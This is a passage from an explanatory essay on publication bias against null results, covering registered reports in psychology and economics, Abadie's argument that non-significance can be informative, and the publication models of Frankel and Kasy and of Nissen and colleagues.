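Chopra and colleagues asked about studies with a single main result, while the average registration in the other project had 16 hypotheses. A paper published for one striking result can also report a dozen null results. Most published results could therefore be null even if journals penalised every study whose main result was null.

Public results also include working papers, which economists can post without an editor's approval. Null results made up 67% of the available results in working papers, 66% in ordinary journals and 51% in the five most prestigious journals. We would expect this pattern if the penalty affected where a null result appears more than whether it appears. But the figure for the top five comes from only 31 studies, and those journals may attract larger trials with more power to detect effects.

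Evidence from ecology gives some support to the idea that results mostly go unpublished for mundane reasons. *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026), a post by the ecologist Jeremy Fox on the blog Dynamic Ecology, describes a 2003 study in which Julia Koricheva examined Finnish and Swedish PhD theses. Non-significant results were no more common in unpublished chapters than in published ones. The thesis writers mostly said they had lacked time or moved on to other subjects. Fox also cites a recent survey in which experimental social scientists gave similar reasons for abandoning projects, including that the results were uninteresting.

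The reasons people give for not publishing are weaker evidence than Koricheva's count. Someone short of time will write up the paper with the best prospects first, and "uninteresting" may mean null, since the economists rated null results as less important. But if null results were the main reason chapters went unpublished, the unpublished chapters should have contained more of them than the published ones, and they did not.

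Fox also questions a standard test for publication bias, the funnel plot, which sets each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so if one side is nearly empty, analysts often conclude that studies are missing. Fox shows two lopsided plots from ecology in which one or two prolific laboratories had produced many of the unusual estimates. He concludes that nobody should assume publication bias exists without better evidence than such plots. His criticism of the plots is fair, but the antidepressant review relied on a list of the trials instead. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues also had such a list, and their results were very different from the review's.

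### Registered reports

If reviewers mark studies down for null results, an obvious remedy is to have them decide before the results exist. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods and commits to publishing the study however it turns out. The *Journal of Development Economics* has adopted the format, and Chopra and colleagues recommend this kind of review.

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

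The 96% is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists find when they test hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need 96% power, and Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that power in psychology is notoriously low. The 44% is more plausible, because studies with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about half of the hypotheses were true. It is also fairly close to the 36% of available results that were significant in the registered economics trials.

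Unpublished nulls alone probably can't explain the gap. To turn a true rate of 44% into a published rate of 96%, journals would have to publish every positive result and only 3% of the nulls, a much lower rate than for the antidepressant trials. Psychologists must also have turned nulls into positives, for example by trying several analyses or by presenting a hypothesis chosen to fit data they had already seen. Registered reports prevent both. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

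They are right to be cautious, because nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a registered report to repeat a doubtful finding, or because they expect a null result and want a guarantee of publication. Suppose that 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary articles were true, compared with about half in registered reports. With 80% power, only 73% of the results in ordinary articles would be positive, so even this large difference would explain little more than half of the gap. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) paired registered reports with closely matched ordinary articles to make the comparison fairer.

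Registered reports would also recover only some of the missing results in economics. The promise of publication gives researchers a reason to finish an analysis, but some results are missing because the intervention never took place.

### When non-significance is more informative

In *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, Abadie (2020) argues that journals' preference for significant results is backwards. He argues that a significant result often carries very little information, while a non-significant one can be highly informative.

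An earlier version, *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018), contains a simple example. A reader's prior for an effect is a bell curve with a mean μ of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 1. A researcher takes n measurements, each with a standard error of 1, and reports only whether their average differs significantly from zero. Before the study, the probability of a significant result is

Φ[(μ√n − 1.96) / √(1 + nσ²)] + Φ[(−μ√n − 1.96) / √(1 + nσ²)],

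where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The two terms are the chances of a significant positive and a significant negative estimate. With 10 measurements they are 64% and 6%, so the reader should expect significance with a probability of 70%.

| Measurements | Chance of significance | Expected effect if significant | Expected effect if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 1.34 | 0.19 |
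| 100 | 91% | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 1.03 | 0.00 |

With 10 measurements, a significant result raises the expected effect by 0.34, while a non-significant one lowers it by 0.81. This is the conservation rule again, since 0.70 × 0.34 and 0.30 × 0.81 are both about 0.24. The non-significant result also cuts the reader's uncertainty from 1 to 0.43, while the significant result leaves it at 0.97. As the sample grows, the reader can be almost certain in advance that the result will be significant, and so learns almost nothing when it is.

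Abadie's conclusion depends on the prior. A bell-curve prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero, so a large enough study is bound to find a significant effect. Abadie thinks this is realistic for, say, an anti-poverty programme, which is unlikely to have no effect at all. If the reader instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the effect is exactly zero, a significant result from a very large study raises the probability of an effect from 50% to 95%. A non-significant result would still be slightly more informative, because it would make an effect of zero almost certain.

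How informative a null result is also depends on power. In the drug trial with 80% power and a prior of 50%, a significant result was less likely than a null one, so it moved belief further. The registered economics trials resemble that case more than Abadie's example. Of their available results, 64% are null. Someone who expected that rate should on average change their mind 1.8 times as much after a significant result as after a null one. Abadie was writing mainly about studies with large data sets, where significance is much easier to reach.

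Readers usually also see the estimate, and then the label "significant" or "not significant" adds nothing. Abadie studies the label alone because so much scientific discussion focuses on it. His argument is a good reason not to call non-significant results uninformative as a class, but it does not show that a particular non-significant result is informative.

### Publishing what changes decisions

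Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, start from the fact that readers have limited attention. In their model, a journal sees a study's estimate X and its standard error S, and publishing it has a cost c, which includes drawing attention away from other studies. Readers then choose a policy, such as a tax rate, and do worse the further it is from the ideal. If the prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best rule is to publish when

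|X − μ| ≥ (1 + S²/σ²)√c.

This is the same as publishing a result when it would move readers' expectations by at least √c. The rule compares the estimate with what people expected, so zero has no special role. Suppose a change of 1 percentage point in the expected effect of the college grants is just large enough to be worth readers' attention. A journal should then publish the null result if experts had predicted 5.7 points, but not if they had predicted 0.2. The reverse holds for the significant result.

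Frankel and Kasy define a null result as one that leaves the decision unchanged. By this definition, the expected estimate of 6.6 might well be a null result, but the unexpected estimate of 1.1 isn't. They conclude that journals should not publish such results, because they take up attention without changing the decision.

A penalty for ordinary null results can also make sense in this model. If a government has no plans to pay for a programme, evidence that the programme does nothing will not change its decision, while evidence of a large benefit might. But when experts expect a large benefit, the government is more likely to be planning the programme already, and the null result is the one that could change its decision. The economists in Chopra and colleagues' experiment thought null results were hardest to publish in this situation, so the value of null results for decisions does not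 explain the penalty they described.

Frankel and Kasy prove that publishing only surprising results biases the published estimates, as does any other publication rule that depends on the estimate. For example, if the true effect is as large as one standard error and journals publish only significant estimates, about 17% of studies qualify, and their average estimate is nearly two and a half times the true effect. Journals can avoid this bias only by ignoring the estimate and choosing studies by their precision.

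In the model, null results matter more when further evidence is on the way. Suppose readers expect an effect of 0, give or take 0.10, and a precise study finds exactly 0 with a standard error of 0.05. Publishing it changes no decision now. But if a later, noisier study finds 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, readers who never saw the earlier study will move to 0.10, while those who did will move only to about 0.03. The precise null result protects them from a likely error. It is most useful when the later evidence is moderately noisy, because very precise evidence would correct readers anyway and very noisy evidence would hardly move them.

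### How a false claim becomes accepted

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) focuses on the long run. In its model, researchers keep testing one claim until readers are nearly certain that it is true or that it is false. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction r of the nulls, and readers update their beliefs as if every result had been published.

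With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, readers multiply their odds by 16 after each positive result and by 0.21 after each null, as in the drug trial. If the claim is false, 5% of studies will be positive and 95% null. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, and the average published result then makes readers more confident in the false claim if

0.05 × ln(16) > r × 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20),

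which is true when r is below about 9%. Below that level, more research makes matters worse. Demanding stronger proof doesn't help either, because readers only need to wait for more of the same biased results. True claims are in little danger, since publication bias favours them.

The threshold rises steeply if researchers inflate their false-positive rate by trying several analyses. If the real rate is 25% while readers still assume 5%, journals have to publish at least 59% of null results to stop the drift towards a false claim. In the antidepressant trials, negative results were about 13% as likely to appear as positive ones, which is just above the 9% threshold but far below 59%. The rough range for the registered economics trials is 60% to 125%, which is above both thresholds, though its lower end barely exceeds 59%.

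The model is pessimistic mainly because the readers in it do not correct for unpublished null results. If they knew that journals published only 10% of nulls, they should count a published positive result as less than 3 to 1 in favour of the claim, instead of 16 to 1, and a published null as about 27 to 1 against it, instead of 5 to 1. Nissen and colleagues reply that researchers can seldom estimate how strong the bias is. Registries make this easier, but only for registered trials.

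Nissen and colleagues also find that false claims become accepted much less often if null results get easier to publish as a claim becomes better established. They think this may already happen in some fields. Early papers in evolutionary ecology all reported that animals with more symmetrical bodies were more attractive or mated more successfully, and null results became more common once the idea was well known. Frankel and Kasy's rule would have the same effect, because a null result is most surprising when nearly everyone believes the claim. But the economists in Chopra and colleagues' experiment thought null results were hardest to publish when experts expect an effect. If they are right about their journals, this safeguard works poorly in economics.

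### What the models assume

Nissen and colleagues see no advantage in selective publication, while Frankel and Kasy recommend it. The main difference is that reading takes no effort in Nissen and colleagues' model. When information takes no effort to absorb, withholding it cannot improve decisions on average, and Frankel and Kasy agree that publishing everything would be best if there were no constraints. Frankel and Kasy also judge a study mostly by the next decision or two, while Nissen and colleagues follow a claim through a long series of studies, in which a small bias can build up.

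The models also differ in how readers interpret the absence of a published result. In Nissen and colleagues' model, readers ignore it. Frankel and Kasy consider both readers who ignore it and readers who allow for unpublished studies, and in their main examples the best publication rule is the same for both. Readers who knew that a large study had taken place, and that journals print only significant results, could even infer a null result when nothing was published, and by Abadie's argument that null might be very informative. In economics that inference would be unsafe, because the registered trials often went unreported because they lacked data or a finished analysis.

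The disagreement matters less if "published" can mean either appearing in a top journal or being available in an online archive. Frankel and Kasy suggest reading their model as a guide to what should appear in top journals, where attention is scarcest. Nissen and colleagues think that posting null results in online archives might make them visible enough. Prestigious journals could then favor surprising results while archives kept every result available, as long as people pooling the evidence used the complete record. But researchers get little credit for writing up null results, and many of the missing results in economics would take real work to finish.
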